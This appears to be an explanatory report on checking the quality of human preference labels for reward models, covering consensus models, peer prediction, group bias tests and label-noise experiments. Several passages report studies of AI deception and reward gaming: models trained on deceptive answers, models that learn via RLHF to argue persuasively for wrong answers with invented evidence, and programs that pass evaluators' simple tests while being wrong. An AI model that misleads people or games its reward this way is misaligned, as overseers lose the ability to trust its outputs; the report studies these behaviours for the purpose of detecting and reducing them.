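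The test extends the calculation for Ana, Ben and Carla. With balanced two-way choices, the correlation between two people is twice their agreement rate minus one, so the three correlations are .48, .32 and .24. These equal .8 × .6, .8 × .4 and .6 × .4, so one number per person accounts for all three. In the theory, this number is the person's competence.

One competence value per person can nearly always reproduce the correlations among three people, but a larger group provides a real test because it has many more correlations than competences. A hundred people, for example, have 4,950 correlations and only 100 competences. Analysts use factor analysis to see how much of the pattern in these correlations a single factor explains. A common rule is that the largest eigenvalue, which measures the strength of the main factor, should be at least three times the next largest.

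Suppose 100 people all agree on half the pairs, and on the other half 60 prefer the blunt response and 40 prefer the gentle one. Two people in the same group always agree, while two people in different groups agree half the time, so their correlation is 0. The two largest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are 60 and 40, a ratio of only 1.5, so a model that assumes one shared answer per pair doesn't fit. The Dawid-Skene method would treat the smaller group as inaccurate.

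The analyst also has to check for negative competences. If every pair set a blunt response against a gentle one, labellers who prefer bluntness would always disagree with those who prefer gentleness. A single factor would explain this pattern, but the smaller group would have negative competence. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) uses a formula that drops the minus sign, so it would give people in both groups the same competence.

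Pothugunta and Lalor used the theory to compare people's answers to the World Values Survey in ten countries with those of ten language models. The models' shared answers on corruption matched people's on at least 80% of questions, but the models agreed with one another more strongly than people did. The study's design may partly explain this stronger agreement, because each model answered under six different prompts and was counted as six respondents. On happiness and well-being, the models' shared answers matched people's on only 36% to 44% of questions.

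Preference datasets often have too little overlap between labellers for the classic version of the test. MultiPref has 227 labellers and four labels per pair, so two labellers have fewer than three pairs in common on average. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) addresses this by using a neural network's representation of each item to share information between similar items. It also allows each group to have its own shared answers.

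Even if a shared answer fits the labels, it may be wrong. Labellers who share a preference for longer responses would pass the test, and a labeller who ignored length would appear less competent. Pothugunta and Lalor warn that a high score shows agreement with the majority, not better knowledge. Agreement may be enough if labellers are meant to represent their community's views, but not if they are meant to judge which lease advice is correct.

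### Rewarding answers that predict other people's

The methods so far take labellers' behaviour as given. Peer prediction gives labellers a reason to be careful and honest by rewarding answers that help predict how others will answer. Unlike a bonus for answering golden questions correctly, this reward doesn't require an answer key.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use this score:

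score = ln(probability of the other person's answer, given yours) − ln(probability of the other person's answer without yours)

Suppose labellers are right 80% of the time and err independently, so that two honest labellers agree on 68% of pairs. The probability that the second labeller chooses A is .50, rising to .68 if the first chooses A. A first labeller who chooses A scores ln(.68/.50), or .31, if the second also chooses A, and ln(.32/.50), or −.45, if the second chooses B. On average, an honest labeller scores .07 per pair, one who tosses a coin scores −.07, and one who deliberately gives the opposite answer scores −.21.

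Qiu and colleagues build on a proof that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof also shows that no other equilibrium gives people a higher reward, but it assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about how people's answers are related. Qiu and colleagues prove an approximate version for people with different beliefs, provided that the group is large and its members' beliefs come from the same population and vary only within limits.

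The proof covers only people who report their own answer or some altered version of it. Labellers could instead agree to always choose the longer response. Their labels would then predict one another perfectly and, once the probabilities reflected this, would earn ln(1/.50), or .69, per pair, which is about ten times the reward for honesty.

The scheme can also underpay an accurate labeller when the other labellers are honest but share a mistake. In an earlier example, a shared taste for length left each labeller right on only 62% of pairs, but any two agreed on 68%, so they would still earn .07. A labeller who was always right would agree with them on only 62% of pairs and earn .02, less than a third as much.

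Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on language models instead of people. A small model, which they call the expert, estimated how much one model's answer helped to predict another's. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The second step restored most of the accuracy lost in the first, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. In other tests, AI judges did worse than chance at detecting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

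Peer prediction was much less successful in some subjects. The correlation between models' scores and their accuracy was about .80 in mathematics and .82 in biology, but .02 in the humanities and −.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest that differing beliefs may explain why the method is less resistant to deception outside science and mathematics. If so, it would be a poor fit for many questions where developers rely on preference labels.

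The method can also fail when deception is common. In one experiment with four models, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones when at least two of the four were deceptive. A smaller expert did better, and Qiu and colleagues found that weak experts often outperform strong ones. They recommend choosing an expert by testing several on questions with known answers, so the developer still needs a small answer key.

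## Testing labels for bias between groups of labellers

Suppose British labellers choose the more cautious of two responses more often than American labellers do. The British labellers may value caution more, or the two groups may understand the task differently. The regression test for predictive bias in risk scores can't distinguish these explanations because it requires an outcome, such as a later arrest. Educational testers can check for bias without an outcome by comparing people's answers to one question with their answers to the rest of the test.

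### Matching people on their other answers

If a mathematics question about cricket scores is harder for Americans than for equally able Britons, it is partly testing knowledge of cricket. Stanford AIMS Lab defines this problem, differential item functioning (DIF), as

P(correct answer | ability, group 1) ≠ P(correct answer | ability, group 2)

A difference in average marks between groups is not differential item functioning (DIF), because one group may know more mathematics. Psychologists use "measurement invariance" for the broader property that a test works the same way in every group.

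With preference labels, the labeller replaces the exam-taker, a pair of responses replaces the question, and a tendency, such as preferring caution, replaces ability. Van der Wal and colleagues, writing about tests for language models, call such substitutions a "translation step" and warn that not every psychometric technique will carry over. The main difference here is that a pair has no correct answer, so a high score means only that someone often chooses the cautious response. The analyst has to decide beforehand which response in each pair is the cautious one.

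Suppose 200 American and 200 British labellers judge the same 21 pairs of responses. In one pair, a manager asks whether to launch a risky plan. One response tells her to launch it today, and the other tells her to "table" it at Monday's meeting. Most Americans take this to mean setting the plan aside, while the British take it to mean putting the plan forward for discussion, which is less cautious. An analyst groups the labellers by how often they chose the cautious response in the other 20 pairs.

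| Cautious choices in the other 20 pairs | Americans choosing "table" | British choosing "table" | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 40 of 100 (40%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 2.67 |
| 7 to 13 | 42 of 60 (70%) | 30 of 60 (50%) | 2.33 |
| 14 to 20 | 36 of 40 (90%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 2.25 |
| Everyone | 118 of 200 (59%) | 118 of 200 (59%) | 1.00 |

British and American labellers chose "table" at the same overall rate. But among labellers who are about equally cautious, Americans chose it more often in every row. This difference doesn't appear in the totals because more of the British labellers are cautious.

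The Mantel-Haenszel procedure combines the rows into one odds ratio. In each row, let a and b be the numbers of Americans who did and did not choose "table", c and d the same numbers for the British, and n the row's total. Then

odds ratio = sum of (a × d / n) / sum of (b × c / n)

The numerator is 40 × 32/140 + 42 × 30/120 + 36 × 20/140, or 24.8. The denominator is 60 × 8/140 + 18 × 30/120 + 4 × 80/140, or 10.2. A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF, but here the ratio is about 2.4, so the odds of choosing "table" are about 2.4 times as high for an American as for an equally cautious Briton.

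A raw gap can also appear without any DIF. Suppose that on another pair, 20%, 50% and 80% of people in the three rows choose the cautious response, whichever country they come from. Overall, 59% of the British and 41% of the Americans choose it, but the Mantel-Haenszel ratio is exactly 1. The gap arises only because the British group contains more cautious people.

Analysts can also adapt the regression test for predictive bias. Instead of predicting later arrest from a risk score, they predict a labeller's choice on one pair from the number of cautious choices that labeller made on other pairs, then compare the intercepts and slopes between groups. If only the intercepts differ, one group is more likely to choose the cautious response at every level of caution. If the slopes differ, the gap between groups changes with the level of caution and may reverse. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure can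 miss a reversal because the opposite gaps cancel out.

Both methods need many people to label the same pairs. With 400 labellers, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 2.4 runs from about 1.5 to 4.0. With 48 labellers in the same proportions, it would run from about 0.6 to 11.

### When a group reads every pair differently

Suppose the instructions say to choose the more cautious response if it is "quite good". Many Americans take this to mean very good, while many Britons take it to mean fairly good. The Americans would therefore apply a higher standard to the cautious response in all 21 pairs, which could be the only reason they seem less cautious.

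No DIF test could reveal this. In the simplest form of the Rasch model, the log-odds of choosing the cautious response are θ − δ, where θ is the labeller's tendency towards caution and δ is how hard it is to choose the cautious response in that pair. If the wording of the instructions adds c to δ on every pair for Americans, then

θ − (δ + c) = (θ − c) − δ

The left side describes people who apply a higher standard to every pair, and the right side describes people who value caution less. Both predict the same choices, so more labels wouldn't show which description is correct.

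DIF tests show only how a pair behaves relative to other pairs. If the wording affected Americans on half the pairs, the analyst would see that the two halves differed but not which half the wording had affected. For example, Sachdeva and Boudol's hate-speech study used a question about sentiment to align people's scale with the language models' scale. After this alignment, questions about respect and insults had similar positions on both scales, but the models had a much higher threshold for saying that a comment called for violence or genocide. If the study had used the genocide question to align the scales, the questions about respect and insults would have seemed to be the ones that differed.

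A developer could test whether the phrase "quite good" causes the gap between the groups by giving a random half of each group instructions that say "fairly good" instead, and checking whether the gap is smaller among those labellers.

### Safety ratings of chatbot conversations

Few, if any, tests for differential item functioning (DIF) have been published on paired preference labels. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend DIF analysis for finding labellers who interpret "helpful" differently, but their main experiments test consistency. Most preference datasets also have too few labels per pair for DIF analysis; MultiPref, for example, has four. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so they seldom judged the same responses, and a gap between countries could reflect what people asked about rather than how they judged the responses.

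The most detailed evidence on groups of labellers comes from safety ratings of single responses. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two sets of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. For the smaller set, 123 people in the United States each rated the chatbot's last reply in all 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 of these people for poor-quality work, such as answering suspiciously fast. The remaining 104 answered 16 questions about each reply, on matters such as harm, unfair bias and misinformation. The researchers counted a rating as "unsafe" if the person answered "yes" to any question, and 33% of ratings were unsafe.

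Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe a conversation in which the user wrote "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 23 Black labellers, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White labellers. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racist violence have made Black Americans more sensitive to the subject.

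That explanation is plausible, but the researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, and a few of the 350 conversations would probably show a gap this large by chance. The gap is also raw, whereas a DIF test would compare Black and White labellers who had called similar numbers of the other 349 replies unsafe. DICES makes such a test possible because every labeller rated every conversation. With only 48 people, though, an odds ratio would have to be above about 4 to be distinguishable from chance, and the raw ratio for this reply is 4.1.

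Safety experts at Google also judged the 350 conversations, and disagreed with the majority view of ordinary labellers on 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. Experts are not always stricter, though. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), a diverse pool of people flagged AI-generated images that reflected social biases, but experts rated the same images safe.

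### Differences within groups

Homan and colleagues analysed 101,286 ratings from 252 people in the United States and India, covering all 1,340 DICES conversations. Their multilevel model estimates how strict each person is, how unsafe each conversation seems, and the effects of race, gender, age and education. The table gives results from their simpler model, which leaves out combinations such as race with gender. Figures above 1 mean more "unsafe" ratings.

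| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| South Asian with White | 3.08 | 2.17 to 4.39 |
| Indigenous with White | 2.27 | 1.24 to 4.23 |
| Black with White | 1.14 | 0.78 to 1.70 |
| East Asian with White | 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.77 |
| Women with men | 1.25 | 0.98 to 1.59 |
| Trend from younger to older | 0.67 | 0.61 to 0.74 |
| One standard deviation stricter, same demographics | 2.46 | 2.25 to 2.74 |

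The paper calls these figures odds ratios, but they probably aren't, because the model it describes is a probit. They can still be compared with one another. One sentence in the paper also gets the direction of the age effect wrong, since the table and charts show that older people gave fewer "unsafe" ratings.

The last row shows how much individuals vary. Two people of the same race, gender, age and education would typically differ by a factor of about 2.8, which is much more than the average gap between Black and White labellers and almost as much as the gap between South Asian and White labellers. Adding demographics to the model barely changed the spread between individuals, which was 2.33 without demographics, 2.46 with them, and 2.25 with combinations included.

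That comparison is only approximate, because 44 people did not report their race and the models with demographics seem to leave them out. This probably also explains why adding demographics improved the measured fit so much. Adding combinations of demographics improved it only slightly.

Homan and colleagues conclude that race matters mainly in combination with other characteristics, but the South Asian figure of 3.08 is evidence against this. In their fuller model, the figure for race alone describes only one reference group, such as men with degrees, so a small figure doesn't mean that race has little effect overall. *Intersectionality in AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the study, warns that the race variable also partly reflects nationality.

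Estimates for some demographic combinations rest on very few people. The 2023 paper calls it "staggering" that Indigenous labellers without a college education were 3.12 times more likely than comparable White labellers to report unsafe content. There were only ten Indigenous labellers, and the interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so there may be no effect. Some researchers favour multilevel models because they pull uncertain estimates towards the average, which should reduce chance findings. *Using Shrinkage in Multilevel Models to Understand Intersectionality* warns that this protection depends on assumptions that are likely to fail. Homan and colleagues' model provides little of it anyway, because it pulls in the estimates for individual people and conversations but hardly affects those for demographic combinations.

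In their analysis closest to a DIF test, Homan and colleagues tested whether groups respond differently to more harmful conversations. The estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating from Indigenous labellers rose from 20% for conversations that experts called benign to 53% for extreme ones. For White labellers, it rose by 11 percentage points. A full DIF test would let the gap between groups vary by individual conversation. Homan and colleagues describe a term that would allow this but leave it out of their main models.

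Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, propose two measures for harm ratings that don't assume everyone uses the scale the same way. The first is the probability that a person or group gives a higher score to a randomly chosen unsafe item than to a randomly chosen safe one. Adding a point to every score leaves this probability unchanged, unless some scores are already at the top of the scale. The second is how steadily the share of unsafe items rises from each score to the next.

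These measures need a reference for which items are unsafe, which can come from trained people following guidelines or from the rest of the crowd. Either way, a group whose view of harm differs from the reference can score as low as a group that isn't paying attention. Mishra and colleagues suggest using the measures to choose responsive labellers from each group. If the reference is the rest of the crowd, choosing labellers this way would favour the members of a minority group who agree most with everyone else.

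*Whose View of Safety?*, which covers images generated from 1,000 prompts, reports that differences between groups depend on the context. An average gap across all items could therefore hide opposite gaps on different kinds of item. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the variation in their measure of how inconsistently people labelled.

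### Text in a group's dialect or about its members

Labellers may also judge text differently depending on its dialect or whom it describes. In African American English, "she been finished that report", with stress on "been", means she finished it long ago. A labeller who doesn't know the construction may mistake it for a grammatical error and mark the response down.

Comparing groups of labellers can reveal bias against a dialect only if some of the labellers know that dialect. If none do, every group may make the same mistake. A more direct check is to write the same response in that dialect and another, then show each version to a comparable group of people. This check doesn't require knowing how good the response is, provided the two versions mean the same thing.

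Homan and colleagues describe research by Maarten Sap and colleagues in which 641 people judged 15 social media posts and 173 people judged about 600 posts. The labellers' backgrounds and attitudes were more closely related to whether they found anti-Black posts offensive than to how they judged posts in African American English. People of every background may have penalised the dialect equally, so the weaker relationship doesn't show that it was treated fairly. Aroyo and colleagues cite work by Matan Halevy and colleagues, which found that bias against African American English passed from labels into models that detect hate speech. Adding a component that recognises the dialect reduced the effect.

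These studies concern ratings of single posts. When labellers choose between two responses, a penalty for dialect largely cancels if both responses use the dialect. But if a user writes in African American English and only one response does the same, the reward model could learn to score that response lower.

Language models used as labellers can have similar problems. Sachdeva and Boudol tested nine models on 5,990 comments and found that the models differed systematically from people in how they responded to the identity of the group a comment targeted.

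### Repair, reweight or model separately

Researchers disagree about whether a difference between groups of labellers is an error. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) treats it as one. The study estimates how often labellers flag inappropriate posts and how often they pass acceptable ones, and finds gaps by gender, age and language. Both measures assume that each post has a right answer. Aroyo and colleagues avoid the word "bias" and argue against removing such differences by default. Ghafouri and colleagues think the developer should fix the question if groups interpret the criterion differently, but that it may be right to personalise the model if their values differ.

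Educational testers usually repair or remove a question with DIF. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) uses language models to predict DIF from a question's wording and highlight the words responsible. The accuracy of these predictions ranges from low to moderately high, depending on the group. A similar tool might help developers decide which pairs to inspect.

Repair is harder to justify for preference labels, because a pair contains the responses that people are supposed to judge. The British labellers understood "table" as British users would, and for those users the response does give less cautious advice. Replacing the word would hide a difference that the reward model should learn. "Quite good" can be replaced without this problem, because it appears only in the instructions, which users never see. Unfortunately, a DIF test would detect the difference over "table" but miss the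 one over "quite good".

A DIF test can find faulty instructions that affect some pairs more than others. For example, if one group takes "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive, its labels will differ from the other groups' mainly on pairs where the warmer response is less informative. But the test might also flag the reply about the lynching tree. Knowing what a lynching tree is doesn't make a labeller's answer less valid, so discarding that conversation would remove information the developer needs. Someone has to examine each flagged pair and decide whether the cause of the difference is relevant to what the label should measure.

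That decision can be difficult. In the study of AI-generated images, comments from East Asian, Black and White women suggested that they may judge harm from other people's point of view more often than other groups do. A developer could remove this difference by specifying whose harm counts, but would then be making a value judgement for the labellers.

Reweighting changes how much each group's labels count without changing the labels themselves. The DICES percentages imply that 53% of labellers will call the lynching-tree reply unsafe if half are Black and half are White, but only 41% will if 15% are Black and 85% are White, which changes the majority verdict. Weights that match a population make sense if labellers are supposed to represent it, but the developer still has to choose the population, such as all adults, the product's users or the people most likely to be harmed.

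Reweighting also makes the results less precise when it relies on a few people. If five labellers out of 100 count for 30% of the total, the result is about as precise as an unweighted average of 43 people. Reweighting changes how much a misreading affects the average, but it cannot correct the misreading.

A developer can instead train a reward model that gives separate scores for each group. This prevents a majority from outvoting a minority, but the variation within groups in DICES suggests that the model would still be wrong about many individuals. Aroyo and colleagues cite a model by Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues that predicts each labeller's answers separately while sharing most of what it learns across labellers. It performed better on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech. A model like this needs enough labels from each person to learn their preferences, and the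 developer still has to decide whose preferences should apply to a new user.

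## Experiments on what labels reward and what label errors do to a reward model

The checks described so far test existing labels for errors. Some experimenters instead change a response, for instance by making it sound more confident, to see whether people judge it differently. Others change the labels to see how this affects a model trained on them.

### Random errors and errors in one direction

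Suppose 120 of the labels for 1,000 pairs of responses are wrong. The better response sounds more confident in 800 of the pairs and less confident in the other 200. Random errors would occur at the same rate in both groups. But if labellers make mistakes only by trusting a confident tone, all 120 errors will be among the 200 pairs.

| | Random errors | Errors that favour confidence |
|---|---|---|
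| Wrong labels overall | 12% | 12% |
| Correct labels where the better response is more confident | 88% | 100% |
| Correct labels where the better response is less confident | 88% | 40% |

With random errors, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the better response a lead of ln(88/12), or about 1.99, on both kinds of pair. The errors make this lead smaller than it should be but don't reverse it. If a reward model had seen only three similar pairs, there would be about a 4% chance that most of their labels were wrong, and the chance would be smaller with more pairs.

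In the last row of the right-hand column, the worse response leads 60 to 40. The earlier example of blunt and gentle answers had the same split, so training could again produce a model that almost always writes the majority's choice, here the worse response. Collecting ten times as many labels would make the estimate of the split more precise but would not put the better response ahead.

### Confident wording and missed errors

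In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether people trust confident answers too much. They had language models summarise news, describe products and write how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative or unsure, or to use complex or simple language. One group of crowdworkers rated the responses' overall quality, a second marked specific kinds of error, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. The researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

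The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive responses. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at .68.

In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues compared overall ratings with the errors that other crowdworkers had marked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors had much less effect. The researchers also showed crowdworkers some responses written for a different request. The crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad overall impression apparently affected their judgement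 of specific qualities, as may have happened with one of the three psychiatrists.

The evidence on assertiveness has three weaknesses. First, the hidden instructions changed what the models wrote as well as how they wrote it. Under the cautious instruction, refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and the researchers had to leave them out of the main analysis. Rewording a fixed set of claims would be a cleaner test. Second, the estimate of the true error rate depends on the researchers' own reading. Third, people saw two responses at a time but rated each one separately, so the ratings don't show how often a confident tone would reverse a choice.

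### What reward models learn from the labels

Later studies have looked for the same problem in reward models. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo marked which of 19 features, such as harmlessness or eloquence, each response had. The study then estimated how much each feature added to an open reward model's scores before and after the model was trained on the dataset.

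Before training, the reward model scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than otherwise similar harmful text, but after training it scored harmless text 2.09 points higher. The reward for eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81. In this case, training on human labels brought the reward model closer to what the designers wanted and reduced the reward for style without eliminating it. When Revel and colleagues rewrote responses in a more positive tone, the reward model's preferences matched the human labels less often.

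Even after training, in 26% of pairs the reward model gave the higher score to the response that people had rejected. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human labels on 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with them both before and after training, but on only 34% of those where it disagreed both times. Revel and colleagues think mislabelled or ambiguous pairs are partly responsible for the reward model's disagreement with the labels. That is plausible, but the two models may also share a bias, as AI judges often do.

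Biases in the labels can grow during training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the data, and that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which response people prefer. Removing such a bias is difficult because the feature may also carry information about quality. In one experiment the paper cites, two methods of correcting for length made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where labellers favoured the longer response. The paper argues that correcting one bias can redirect training towards another.

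### More convincing but no more correct

If a reward model has learned which errors people overlook, a language model trained on its scores may learn to make those errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known answers: choosing between two answers to a question about a long passage and arguing for the choice, and writing computer programs.

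For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on votes from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, and the other on people's verdicts on similar arguments. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated their evaluators, who usually checked programs with a few simple tests.

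Thirty-five readers and ten computing students then judged responses from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes per response and the students had ten minutes.

| Reward used in training | Rise in human approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
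| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. After training on verdicts about arguments, the model was so persuasive that readers' judgments were less accurate than chance. Some of its arguments used invented evidence. Programs written after training were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test that the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

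*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but the training software cut them to fewer than 500. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened examples as lacking enough information to identify the right answer. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right.

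The critics repeated the training with Arena votes, using a newer Llama model, the full passage and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again and hid them from the reward model, the newer model learned little, but it showed no reward hacking, which they define as accuracy falling while reward rises.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but in their last run the hacking was absent even with the text missing, so the newer model or the reasoning step may have prevented it. Their definition of reward hacking also excludes a model that grows more persuasive while its accuracy stays flat, which is what the original paper described. They did not repeat the human study, so they don't know whether people found the newer model's wrong answers more convincing.

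*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that truncated text is common in training software, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long document. The second point is reasonable, but the first is weaker because a developer who wanted correct answers would let the reward model read the passage.

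The readers accepted about 70% of one model's wrong answers, even though they could see the whole passage and earned more for correct verdicts. The criticism doesn't affect this finding. It is about how often ordinary RLHF produces such answers, and the critics agree that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

### Questions with no checkable answer

These experiments worked because the researchers could check the answers. Nobody can count how often labellers choose the wrong poem about a goldfish.

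An experimenter who doesn't know whether the advice works can still measure whether a particular feature changes people's choices. Suppose two responses to the man with a bad back recommend the same exercises, one hesitantly and the other confidently, and 65% of labellers choose the confident one. The confident tone then raises the reward model's score by ln(65/35), or about 0.62.

Whether the 0.62 is an error is a separate question, and the answer depends on how much the tone should count, which someone has to decide. Confident wording can't make a false claim true, but it might persuade the man to keep exercising through an unpleasant first two weeks, which would make the confident response better for him. It might also stop him from seeing a doctor if the exercises fail.

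Labellers may also make errors at a different rate on questions nobody can check. Wen and colleagues asked people whether an answer was correct, which is a different task from choosing the response they prefer. A confident tone might have more influence when there are no facts to contradict it, or less when people are consulting their own taste. Error rates on golden questions may not apply to such questions either, because golden questions have clear answers by design. The experiments still give developers good reason to test whether confidence sways labellers on uncheckable questions, since it misled them even when they could have checked.

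### Adding errors on purpose

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how the rate of label errors affects a trained model. They trained a large reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. From those scores they labelled pairs of summaries and chat responses, with error rates from 5% to 50%. They then trained a smaller language model on the labels by direct preference optimisation, and counted how often the large reward model preferred its responses to those of the starting model.

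At error rates below 30%, ten extra percentage points of error lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, and did harm only at 50%. This fits the example at the start of the section, because with 45% random errors a small majority of labels are still correct.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate of label errors matters but the type does not. They tested three types: reversing labels at random, reversing them more often when the responses were close in quality, and adding random noise to each response's score. None of these consistently favours one kind of response, such as long, confident or flattering ones, so the conclusion doesn't extend to errors that do. The experiment also couldn't detect errors that human labellers share, because it treated the large reward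 model's scores as true, including any errors the model had learned from human labels.

Other researchers have also tested their methods against random errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reverses the labels on a fixed share of randomly chosen pairs, which it calls a standard protocol. A method can pass this test and still learn a bias that labellers share. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) more realistically lets the chance of a reversed label depend on the content and on how the two responses compare. But it assumes that errors usually come from outside influences rather than people's own judgement. Under that assumption, a sincere preference for confident answers among labellers would count as something the reward model should learn.

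Estimates of the error rate in real data also don't separate random errors from errors that favour one kind of response. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 38.97% of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data is noise, which is close to the 37% of comparisons on which Anthropic's researchers disagreed with crowdworkers. The results from Gao and colleagues suggest that training would still work, though less well, if all of this noise were random, but they don't show that it would work if much of the noise favours one kind of response.

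In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) added label errors that consistently favoured one kind of response. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses. In a second experiment, they reversed 4.17% to favour sycophantic responses, which flatter or agree with the user. They then tried to find the altered labels using influence functions, which estimate how much each training label raises or lowers a reward model's error on a chosen set of test pairs. This worked better than asking GPT-4o to find them or searching for outliers.

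To use the method, someone has to know which bias to look for and supply test pairs that are free of it. To find labels that favoured length, Min and colleagues used 2,629 pairs in which the preferred response was helpful and short. To find labels that favoured sycophancy, they used 171 pairs in which the preferred response was helpful and objective. If the people who chose the test pairs preferred longer responses, the method could flag the correct labels instead.

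When the researchers applied the method to the original dataset, human reviewers judged 47 of 100 flagged labels to be wrong. Because the method had picked out suspicious labels, this figure does not estimate the error rate in the whole dataset. It should also be compared with the rate for randomly chosen labels, since reviewers would probably have disputed many of those too, given how often Anthropic's researchers disagreed with crowdworkers.

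### Removing or reversing doubtful labels

One way to handle doubtful labels is to remove them. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on most of Anthropic's dataset. They ranked the pairs by the gap between the scores it gave the two responses, kept those with the largest gaps, and trained a new reward model on them. They then used the new reward model to train a language model, and used GPT-4 to compare its responses with the ones people had preferred in the original dataset.

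Filtering raised the win rate from 64.8% to 69.9% for a small open version of Llama, from 80.1% to 89.8% for Llama 2, and from 64.3% to 75.0% for Mistral. Each result is for the share of the data that worked best, which was between 40% and 60%. Random subsets did less well.

GPT-4 may have been a poor choice of judge. Lin and colleagues had also used it to label 512 of the training pairs. Its labels matched the human ones on 83% of the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, but on fewer than half of the fifth with the smallest. Keeping the pairs with large gaps therefore tended to keep labels that matched GPT-4's, so a model trained on them should score well with GPT-4 as judge even if the discarded labels were correct.

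Filtering also left the reward models' accuracy on held-out labels about the same but made them more confident, with larger gaps between scores. Larger gaps have the same effect as a smaller penalty τ for moving away from the starting model. Unless the researchers rescaled the scores, some of the improvement could have come from this weaker effective penalty rather than from better labels.

*RLTHF* (2025) reversed human labels that differed from a model's, instead of removing them. This changed 25% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset and 20% in OpenAI's summarisation dataset. The paper concludes that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled, because models trained on the altered labels won more often. Its other experiments then used the altered labels as the ground truth, so a model's label had replaced a person's for up to a quarter of the pairs.

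Stiennon and colleagues, by contrast, found that filtering generally made their reward model less accurate. The studies are hard to compare because they changed different labels and measured different results.

| Study | Change to the labels | Result measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Several kinds of filtering | Accuracy of the reward model | Generally worse |
| Gao and colleagues | Filtered by confidence, after adding random errors | Win rate, judged by the reward model that defined the truth | Better for some types of error |
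| Lin and colleagues | Kept the pairs with the largest score gaps | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 | 5 to 11 points better |
| *RLTHF* | Reversed labels that a model disputed | Win rate against the starting model | 51.0% to 55.7% on Anthropic's data, 59.4% to 60.2% on summaries |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because Lin and colleagues also didn't find that filtering made reward models more accurate on human labels. Their gains appeared when an AI judge compared the final models.

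None of these four studies shows that removing inconsistent labellers improves a trained model. In the title of Lin and colleagues' paper, "consistent" refers to score gaps of similar size, not to labellers who repeat their choices. Ghafouri and colleagues selected labellers by a measure of consistency, but left open how this selection affects a trained model.

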